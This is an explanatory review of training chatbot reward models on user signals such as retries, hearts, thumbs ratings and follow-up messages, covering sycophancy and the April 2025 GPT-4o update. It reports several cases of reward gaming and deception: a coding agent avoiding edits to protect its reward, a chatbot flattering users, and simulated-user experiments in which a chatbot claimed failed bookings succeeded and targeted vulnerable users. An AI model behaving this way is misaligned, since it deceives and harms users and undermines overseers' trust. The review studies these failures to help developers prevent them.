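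Now suppose the bad replies are confusing, and half of the users who would have left instead ask what the chatbot meant. Users then leave after only 6% of the bad replies, so the bad replies look better than the good ones. Increasing the data from 62,000 rows to 24 million, as Chai did, shrinks random error by a factor of about 20 but does not change this kind of error.

Slow replies can cause either kind of error. If replies are slow because the servers are busy, more users leave, whether the reply is good or bad. But if long replies are slower because they take longer to generate, the classifier learns from the extra departures that users dislike length.

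Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity. This does little harm when all the candidate replies belong to the same activity. But a reply that turns an ordinary chat flirtatious could get a higher score just for resembling romantic role-play.

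A small number of consistent labeling errors can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy. In the *WildReward* dataset of about 186,000 examples, a language model found about 572 cases, or 0.3%, in which users had complained about a justified refusal. Correcting these labels raised the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where the chatbot should refuse. The correction was worthwhile, but it also made the model worse at preferring a helpful reply to an unnecessary refusal, with accuracy falling from 97.0% to 72.0%.

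### Designs that reduce the errors

Many of these problems disappear when the same user compares two replies, as in ordinary preference data, provided the app displays both at the same speed and in random positions. Retries produce a rough version of this comparison, since the user sees both the original reply and its replacement. But the later reply is almost automatically counted as better, because people stop when they are either satisfied or tired of retrying.

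In long conversations, tests that compare two replies also have the problem that the reply chosen at each turn affects the rest of the conversation. When Meta's annotators compared two chatbots, the team continued each conversation with one of the two replies at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. This kept the conversation history from favouring either chatbot.

A live app can randomize which reply users see without asking them anything. Under best-of-4, users never see the three losing candidates, so those replies get no labels. If the app showed a randomly chosen candidate in a small share of conversations, developers could learn about replies that the old reward model undervalued. The users who saw each kind of reply would also differ only by chance. However, some users would get worse replies. Randomization also can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing. If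 confusing replies cause users to send more messages, a label based on continued conversation will still favor those replies in a randomized test.

Developers can also account for each user's habits. Suppose one user gives hearts to a tenth of all replies and another to one in a thousand. If the generous user mostly does fantasy role-play, a simple classifier may conclude that fantasy earns hearts. Giving each user a personal baseline,

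log-odds of a heart = score of the reply + the user's usual tendency

makes the classifier compare the replies a person liked with others that the same person saw.

Users also want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Jin and colleagues therefore gave their reward model a summary of each user's past preferences. The resulting chatbot did better on a standard test of following instructions than one trained with rewards that ignored the user. In *WildReward*, reward models also did consistently better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

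Morandi and Viswanathan correct average ratings by grouping conversations by topic and estimating how willing users are to rate in each group. They tested this on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points with outside knowledge of how often users rate, and by 22 to 33 points without it.

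They suggest that a company can get this knowledge from its own counts of thumbs up and down, which seems too optimistic. In the earlier example, both chatbots had 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, even though dissatisfied users were ten times as willing to rate as satisfied users in one case and equally willing in the other. Asking a random sample of users would be more reliable if most of them answered. The method also estimates average quality, so it doesn't correct the labels on individual replies.

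Developers can get many more labels from users' next messages than from thumbs buttons. Google's team found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. The user's message can also guide a rewrite of the failed reply, which can then be compared with the original. Jin and colleagues found that such rewrites improved a chatbot, but only with careful filtering.

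Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results using complaints to generate training data. They had GPT-4o-mini answer WildChat prompts again after a user complained, with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned a small chatbot on the new answers. Including the complaint raised the chatbot's score on short, simple questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered its score on longer, more complex requests from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason is that users had already stated clearly what they wanted in the longer requests, while the chatbot had learned to look for unstated wishes.

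## Which user signal led to a better chatbot?

The best signal depends on the measure of success. In Chai's tests, a reward model trained on whether users continued the conversation produced the longest conversations, but one trained on retries led more users to return after thirty days. A label combining the two signals did at least as well as retries alone. Other teams have trained on hearts, thumbs and follow-up messages, but they mostly checked whether the signal itself improved or measured the chatbot's benchmark scores, which is weak evidence that users will return.

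### Chai's thirty-day test

At 12 million rows, reward models trained on continuation labels lengthened conversations by 50.9%, compared with 20.6% for those trained on retry labels. But measuring conversation length favours continuation labels, so Irvine and colleagues ran a second test that followed new users for a month.

They trained three versions of the smallest reward model. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, one whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and one whether both would happen. Each version served its own group of users, and a fourth group had no reward model. The table shows the changes relative to that fourth group:

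| Label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1 ± 4.4% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7 ± 4.5% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3 ± 4.5% |

The retry label hardly lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as the continuation label. (These are relative changes. If 100 out of 1,000 new users would have returned on day 30 without a reward model, the combined label would bring back about 130.)

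Irvine and colleagues don't define the ± figures. If they are standard errors, retries lead continuation by 12.6 points, or about two standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. The evidence is probably a little stronger, because both labels share a control group and so share some of the same error. The combined label leads retries by 5.6 points, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. It leads continuation by 18.2 points, or nearly three standard errors. The safest conclusion is that a developer who already uses continuation labels should add retries to them.

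Fewer retries can't explain the difference in retention. All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, and the continuation model reduced them slightly more than the retry model did. A developer choosing by either short-term measure would have picked the continuation label, which did worst on retention.

One possible reason is that some replies prolong a conversation without making the app worth returning to. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This is a correlation in a group that included very heavy users, but a classifier trained on continuation labels would still learn it.

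Retries may also be more informative than they seem. MiniMax, which develops a role-play chatbot, reports that users tend to regenerate replies at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to get the moment exactly right. If Chai's users did the same, the reward model would have learned the most from retry labels about the replies users cared about most. Chai's test can't show whether either explanation is correct.

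The gain in retention grew over the month roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. This pattern fits a power law, in which the remaining users become less and less likely to leave, better than the exponential drop-out that Irvine and colleagues suggest. If users dropped out exponentially and the reward model slowed the rate, as they propose, the gain would grow in proportion to the number of days itself. If the gain starts near zero on day 1, half of the day-30 gain should be visible by day 5 or 6, so a developer could drop the weakest labels early.

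### Star ratings

Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by 8.7 ± 2.5% with a threshold of two stars, 9.8 ± 2.6% with three, and 1.2 ± 2.5% with four. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

The distribution of ratings helps explain this. With a threshold of four stars, about 70% of the replies labelled bad are three-star replies, which users liked reasonably well. The reward model therefore mostly learns to separate good replies from slightly better ones.

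Star ratings look less useful than the continuation label, but the reward models trained on them probably had far less data. If users rated 1% of replies, the full collection of 50 million would contain about 500,000 ratings. For that many rows, the fitted line for continuation labels predicts a gain of about 15%, which is much closer to the 9.8% from the best star label. Each star rating might therefore be nearly as informative as a continuation label. Irvine and colleagues didn't report how the star labels affected retention.

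### Why Meta gave user signals a minor role

Nie and colleagues on Meta's social chatbot team trained classifiers for five signals: another message within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. They ended up using only the another-message and thumbs-up signals.

Annotators' choices remained the main source of reward because the team could control them. For instance, it could discard pairs in which one reply was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the reward model didn't learn to judge by those features. The team had no such control over what users reacted to.

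The continuation and thumbs-up classifiers were kept because their results were the most consistent. In a small study, they ranked chatbot versions in broadly the same order as the main reward model, and their scores tended to rise from V7 to V12. This only modestly supports using them, since a signal that matches the main reward model may add little to it. V12 also reduced engagement depth, a failure that the user signals apparently did not clearly reveal.

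Even these two classifiers had biases that reinforcement learning could exploit, such as the tendency of users to give a thumbs-up when a conversation is ending. The team used them only to choose training examples, in a process called rejection sampling:

1. Take a stored conversation and have a chatbot write several replies.
2. Rank the replies by their reward scores, with the user-signal scores as an extra input.
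3. Keep the top reply if its score is high enough, and train the next chatbot to imitate it.

A biased score does less harm here because it is only used to pick from a few replies written by an existing chatbot. Under reinforcement learning, each update can move the policy further towards whatever the classifier overrates. Meta's release tests changed many things at once, so they don't show how much the two signals contributed.

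### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

A different team at Meta did use a user signal in policy training. Han and colleagues first checked which reactions correlated with retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the Meta AI assistant. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who already like a product may leave more hearts and come back more often.

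The heart classifier predicted the results of live tests well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in those tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test didn't show whether the scores would stay reliable for a chatbot trained that way.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

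| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart figures come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. Since users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, that means roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the middle version and 1,280 for the last. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval treats every prompt as independent, although a single user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

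Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful, which may be an improvement for some users. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

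Han and colleagues didn't report whether retention changed in the live test. Their regression suggests any effect on retention through hearts would be tiny. A 28% increase takes the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, a rise of 0.028 percentage points. If a 10-point rise in the heart rate goes with 8% higher odds of retention, a 0.028-point rise goes with about 0.02% higher odds. The regression isn't a causal estimate, and a warmer tone could also affect users who never leave hearts, but the regression gives no reason to expect noticeably more returning users from 28% more hearts.

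### A coding assistant trained on live reactions

Some products offer a signal that reflects usefulness more closely than a heart does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses to its work, with a new version as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained, which avoids most of the problems of old preference data.

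In an A/B test, edits by the new version of the agent stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A surviving edit is good evidence that the user found it acceptable. However, the new version was also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

This signal could be exploited too. Part of the reward came from the quality of the agent's edits, and the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The team noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Training on hearts, by contrast, made the chatbot ask fewer questions, so the choice of signal can affect whether a chatbot asks too many questions or too few.

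### Which features of the next message help?

A follow-up message gives developers several possible labels, and they can compare these on the same data. Pang and colleagues did this with the BlenderBot conversations, putting classifiers for other features of the next message through the same test as the "will the user write back" classifier. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons with ordinary replies won minus the percentage lost:

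| What the classifier predicted about the next message | Lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary replies, no classifier) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes one | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| It has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| It has at least 5 words and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| It has at least 5 words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

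Only the leads of 12.0 and 9.5 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and those two are too close to rank. The joy label looks like the better choice because it halved the share of controversial replies. The 20-word label made replies more unfriendly, perhaps because annoyed users can also write long messages. The experiment is from 2023 and used a small chatbot, but it cleanly shows that the choice of label can matter when the amount of data is fixed.

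### Reward models trained on complaints and praise

*WildReward* sorts follow-up messages into four levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection (1) to explicit praise (4), and leaves out those with no clear feedback. Its reward for a reply is the expected level:

reward = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Because the levels are ordered, the reward model can learn that a correction is better than a rejection, which a yes/no label would hide.

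The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more appealing style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. This is likely because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, while annotators may be impressed by them. The model's accuracy on human preference votes was ordinary, at 62.5% compared with 59.2% to 64.6% for the others, and its RewardBench score of 86.0 was well below the best score of 95.1. The comparison also left out newer models such as Skywork-Reward-V2. Follow-up messages can evidently replace annotators for some purposes, but these results don't show that they are better overall.

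### How much do the user's words add?

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot to prefer rewrites guided by users' complaints. Ten participants preferred the trained chatbot's replies to those of the original chatbot 72.6% of the time. The team's other method, based on each user's past preferences, reached 74.0%.

However, most of the improvement didn't depend on the complaint. An automatic judge compared the chatbots' replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained chatbot won 32.5% of the time. After training on rewrites produced without access to the complaint or the failed reply, it won 46.3%, and after training on rewrites guided by the complaint, it won 52.0%. The user's words therefore account for about 6 of the 20 points gained on this measure, and they added only half a point on AlpacaEval, a standard test.

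The method also relied on ordinary preference data, through an existing reward model that filtered out bad rewrites. Without that filtering, the gain in the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

### Training directly on follow-ups

It is also possible to do without both the rewrite and the reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the chatbot's own ability to understand a complaint. The chatbot processes its old reply twice, once with the original conversation and once with the user's follow-up added as a hint. Each token in the reply then gets the score

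log [P(token, given the follow-up) / P(token, without it)]

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the follow-up lowers the probability of the token after "YES" from 0.40 to 0.04, that token gets a score of log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the chatbot learns almost nothing. This is useful when most follow-ups in the data contain no feedback.

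The team trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
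| Arena Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The selected conversations gave larger gains on every test, so the choice of follow-ups matters as well as the number. The gains also varied between chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, while two 7-billion-parameter models gained only about a point on AlpacaEval. None of these tests involved live users.

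Learning from individual complaints also raises the question of how widely to apply them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can imply several changes, each suited to different circumstances, or justify no lasting change. Someone who wants a one-word answer about water may want a full paragraph about a medical symptom. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can adapt quickly to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the trained chatbot beat its original version more than 85% of the time. They warn that the method can't tell honest feedback from an attempt to push the chatbot towards unsafe behaviour, and the chatbot could pick up bad habits from one user just as quickly.

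## Can more data correct a misleading signal?

More data can't correct a misleading signal. It makes a reward model better at predicting how users react, and if users react well to flattery, the model learns to score flattery highly. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it trained a version of ChatGPT partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had to withdraw it within days. A different kind of information, such as users' later judgments of whether an answer was useful, can help, but developers have published little evidence on how well any remedy works.

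### More certain of the wrong answer

Suppose users ask a chatbot to assess their business plans, and 30% of them press retry after an accurate but unwelcome answer, compared with 10% after a flattering one. The developer wants accurate answers, but the retry rule favours flattering ones.

With n observations of each answer, the standard error of the gap between the two retry rates is

√(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.1 × 0.9/n)

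With 50 observations of each, the standard error of the difference in retry rates is 7.7 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is 2.6 standard errors. With 5,000 of each, it is 26 standard errors. With only five of each, the accurate answer would get fewer retries by luck about one time in ten, which would produce the correct ranking. More data removes that chance.

The error in the measured gap has a random part and a systematic part:

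average squared error = bias² + variance/n

Suppose that users who fully understood both answers would retry the flattering one 10 points more often than the other. If the retry data instead converges on the flattering answer being retried 20 points less often, the bias is 30 points. The typical total error is 31.0 points with 50 observations of each answer and 30.0 points with 5,000, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by about 3%.

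Testing on held-out data won't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same bias. The reward model's accuracy at predicting retries would rise as its scores for business advice became less accurate.

More data reduces some biases. WorldPM relied less on length as its training set grew, because the forum votes included many cases in which the shorter answer won. The retry data in this example contains no such evidence against flattery.

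### Selecting for errors

As in the earlier best-of-4 calculation, suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus an independent Gaussian error. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score to believe:

expected gold reward = average gold reward + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the gold reward and E is the variance of the error.

If V = 1 and E = 3, a reply that scores 4 points above average has an expected gold reward only 1 point above average. Suppose 2 of the 3 units of error variance come from random labeling mistakes, and 1 comes from a consistent quirk, such as users' fondness for exclamation marks. Unlimited data would remove the random part, so a reply with the same score would have an expected gold reward 2 points above average. The other 2 points would still come from the quirk.

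This kind of error only wastes effort, since a higher score still means a better reply on average. Flattery is more harmful because the error is largest for the worst replies. If the covariance between the gold reward and the error is −1.5, the multiplier in the formula changes from 1/4 to (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 3 − 3), or −0.5, so each extra point of score lowers the expected quality by half a point.

To show what can go wrong with human labels, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from people's feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

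### How optimization magnifies a small bias

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a bias in annotators' choices reaches the chatbot.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a reply that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives the agreeing reply a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The policy that maximizes average reward − β × KL multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the chatbot originally wrote the two replies equally often, the KL penalty determines how often it now agrees:

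| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Share of replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A 60–40 split among annotators has become a 98–2 split in the chatbot's replies. The same amplification makes RLHF useful when the majority is right, because it turns a modest preference for good replies into reliable behaviour.

The change also depends on the original chatbot. Shapira and colleagues show that it scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original chatbot's replies that agree with the mistake. If the chatbot almost never agreed to begin with, training has little agreement to amplify.

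They also show that a reward model can prefer corrections on average and still make a chatbot more sycophantic. Suppose half of the chatbot's replies agree with the mistake and half correct it. The reward model scores corrections 0.5 and nearly all agreeing replies 0, but one in a hundred agreeing replies contains a phrase that raises its score to 3. Under best-of-4, the share of agreeing replies falls from 50% to about 8%. Under best-of-256, most pools contain at least one of these rare high-scoring replies, and the share rises to about 72%. A developer who tested only best-of-4 would conclude that the reward model reduces sycophancy.

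In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted whether a chatbot would become more or less sycophantic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that bias from shifts in raters' state can also enter the reward model and grow during optimization.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

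The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a shortage of ratings is an unlikely explanation.

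The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' positive reactions.

Afterwards it promised to add such a test and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback.

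Neither account includes an experiment with the thumbs reward removed, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. OpenAI writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

Later reporting suggests that OpenAI had also looked at whether users came back. For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the A/B tests preferred the April version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

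Chai's results made retention look like a better signal than conversation length, but at OpenAI a measure of daily returns favoured the version the company had to withdraw. Daily returns during an A/B test may not predict who is still using the product a month later, though. The complaints after release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the A/B test may also have correctly measured what most users liked, and what they liked may have been bad for some of them.

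OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. These cases show why an error in the training signal could be serious, though not what part the signal played in them.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) that Altman asked staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Using these signals had greatly increased the number of daily users, and Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects.

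According to the same Wall Street Journal story, GPT-4o had learned from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some employees warned that relying too much on them could make the model unsafe. Head-to-head comparisons avoid many of the problems with thumbs ratings and retries, but if the account is right, neither the cleaner format nor the huge amount of data was enough to prevent sycophancy.

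### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a chatbot might learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used language models to play the users, partly because an experiment on real people could have harmed them. They trained the chatbot directly on the simulated users' ratings of its conversations, without a separate reward model, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

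The conversations covered emotional support, help with bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. The starting chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, already had safety training and mostly behaved well. When all the simulated users rewarded bad replies, the chatbot learned within a few cycles to encourage harmful habits, report failed bookings as successful, and agree with extreme political views. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

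In the emotional-support setting, even when only 2% of users were easy to exploit, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and gave them harmful replies, while treating everyone else properly.

An average over all users could easily miss this. If half of the vulnerable 2% who would normally have returned stopped using the app, overall retention would fall by only 1%. The margin of error in Chai's thirty-day test was more than four times as large. The vulnerable users might instead return more often, which would make the harmful version look better.

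A larger dataset may even make it easier for a model to learn to target vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, too few for most models to learn to treat them differently, while a sample of a million would contain about 20,000. Williams and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data to test this.

The simulation shows that a chatbot can learn these behaviours, but not how often training on real ratings would produce them. The team assumed that the simulated users would reward harmful replies, and acknowledges that this was unrealistic in some settings. The background information also usually made vulnerable users easy to spot, although the result held when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

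Evidence from real people supports parts of the result. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which chatbots trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update showed that a live chatbot can become sycophantic when user ratings are part of its reward. Nobody has reported a live product that learned to target a small group. Han and colleagues' chatbot, which Meta trained to earn hearts, developed the much milder habit of saying goodbye too often. The averages they published would not have revealed targeting.

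### Is engagement a fair measure of value?

There is a good case for training a chatbot on engagement if it is meant to entertain. Irvine and colleagues argue that the purpose of a social chatbot is to be enjoyable, and that people who enjoy talking to it will talk for longer and come back. They consider it difficult and expensive to use paid annotators, who have to guess how much a stranger would enjoy a reply. A user who returns after a month is choosing to use their own time, and has had a while to think about whether the chatbot is worth it.

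However, people often do things they would prefer not to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their mathematical model is about social media, but the items a user consumes could equally be chatbot replies. Each user has a reflective side, which knows what is worthwhile, and an impulsive side, which sometimes carries on regardless. After each item:

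- with probability q, the reflective side still has something to gain from another item
- with probability p, the impulsive side takes the next item without asking whether it is worthwhile

The average session then has 1/(1 − q) useful items and p/(1 − p) items that the user regrets. Suppose a useful item is worth 2, a regretted one is worth 0, and the time spent on either costs 1:

| Version of the app | Useful items | Regretted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
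|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.95, p = 0.5) | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.9, p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The second and third versions lengthen sessions by a similar amount, but one doubles the value to the user and the other nearly eliminates it. A developer who recorded only session length couldn't tell them apart, no matter how many sessions the data covered.

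Retention is more informative here, because a user's reflective side decides whether to open the app at all. It would choose not to open the fourth version, so users would suddenly quit after a long period of rising engagement. But this warning would come late, because users would keep returning to the third version even though they got only a ninth of the original value from it.

Retention is also a misleading signal if users open the app on impulse or never find out that an answer was bad. Someone whose chatbot praises a hopeless business plan may return happily for months. Engagement is therefore a more reasonable goal for a role-play app than for one that gives health or financial advice, although users can come to depend on a role-play app as well.

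OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, and it treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign of usefulness. But OpenAI also reports, from research with MIT, that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users, which makes daily returns harder to interpret. This was only a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

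Users disagree about where the line is. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some objected that its replacement lacked the same warmth. Their loyalty could be evidence that GPT-4o was valuable to them or that they had become too attached to it, and usage data can't show which.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

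**Mixing signals** helps if the signals make different mistakes, which is why Meta kept annotators' choices as its main reward. Chai's combination of retries and continued conversations did well on retention. But the result depends on the weights. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 2 points lower on users' ratings. The accurate answer wins by 0.4 points if the ratings have a weight of 20%, but loses by 0.2 points if they have a weight of 40%. With more ratings, the developer could measure the 2-point gap more precisely but still wouldn't know which weight to choose.

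Delayed surveys add new information because users can judge an answer after trying it out. In the invented retry example, suppose the developer asks users a month later whether the advice was useful, and 60% of those who got the accurate answer say yes, compared with 40% of those who got flattery. With 200 replies from each group, this gap is about four standard errors, so the 400 replies would correct a ranking that millions of retries had got wrong.

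This is probably the most promising remedy, but the support for it is mostly theoretical. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data of this kind can help a platform learn how its content affects users. OpenAI says it is improving its measures of long-term usefulness but has not published results. Surveys also miss people who don't answer and harms that users never notice.

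**Limiting optimization** reduces the damage but doesn't remove the bias. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early, so it also gave up some of the benefit. Even weak optimization can be too much if the unwanted behaviour is already common. If half of a chatbot's replies are flattering and the reward model always scores those higher, picking the top-scoring reply out of four raises the share to 94%. The same selection raises a share of 0.5% to only 2%.

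Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. The penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and corrects only a bias the developer already knows about.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced bad behaviour, but it worked less well than they expected. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

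OpenAI released its update without a separate test for sycophancy. Such tests are necessary, but a standard benchmark may not be enough. The most harmful chatbots in the simulation often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the behaviour.

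A judge model recognized the overt cases when it read replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, but it missed some of the subtler ones. Developers should therefore test on conversations like those the ratings came from, and look separately at groups who may be easy to exploit. They should also have people talk to the chatbot, because at OpenAI it was human testers who noticed something wrong before the release.
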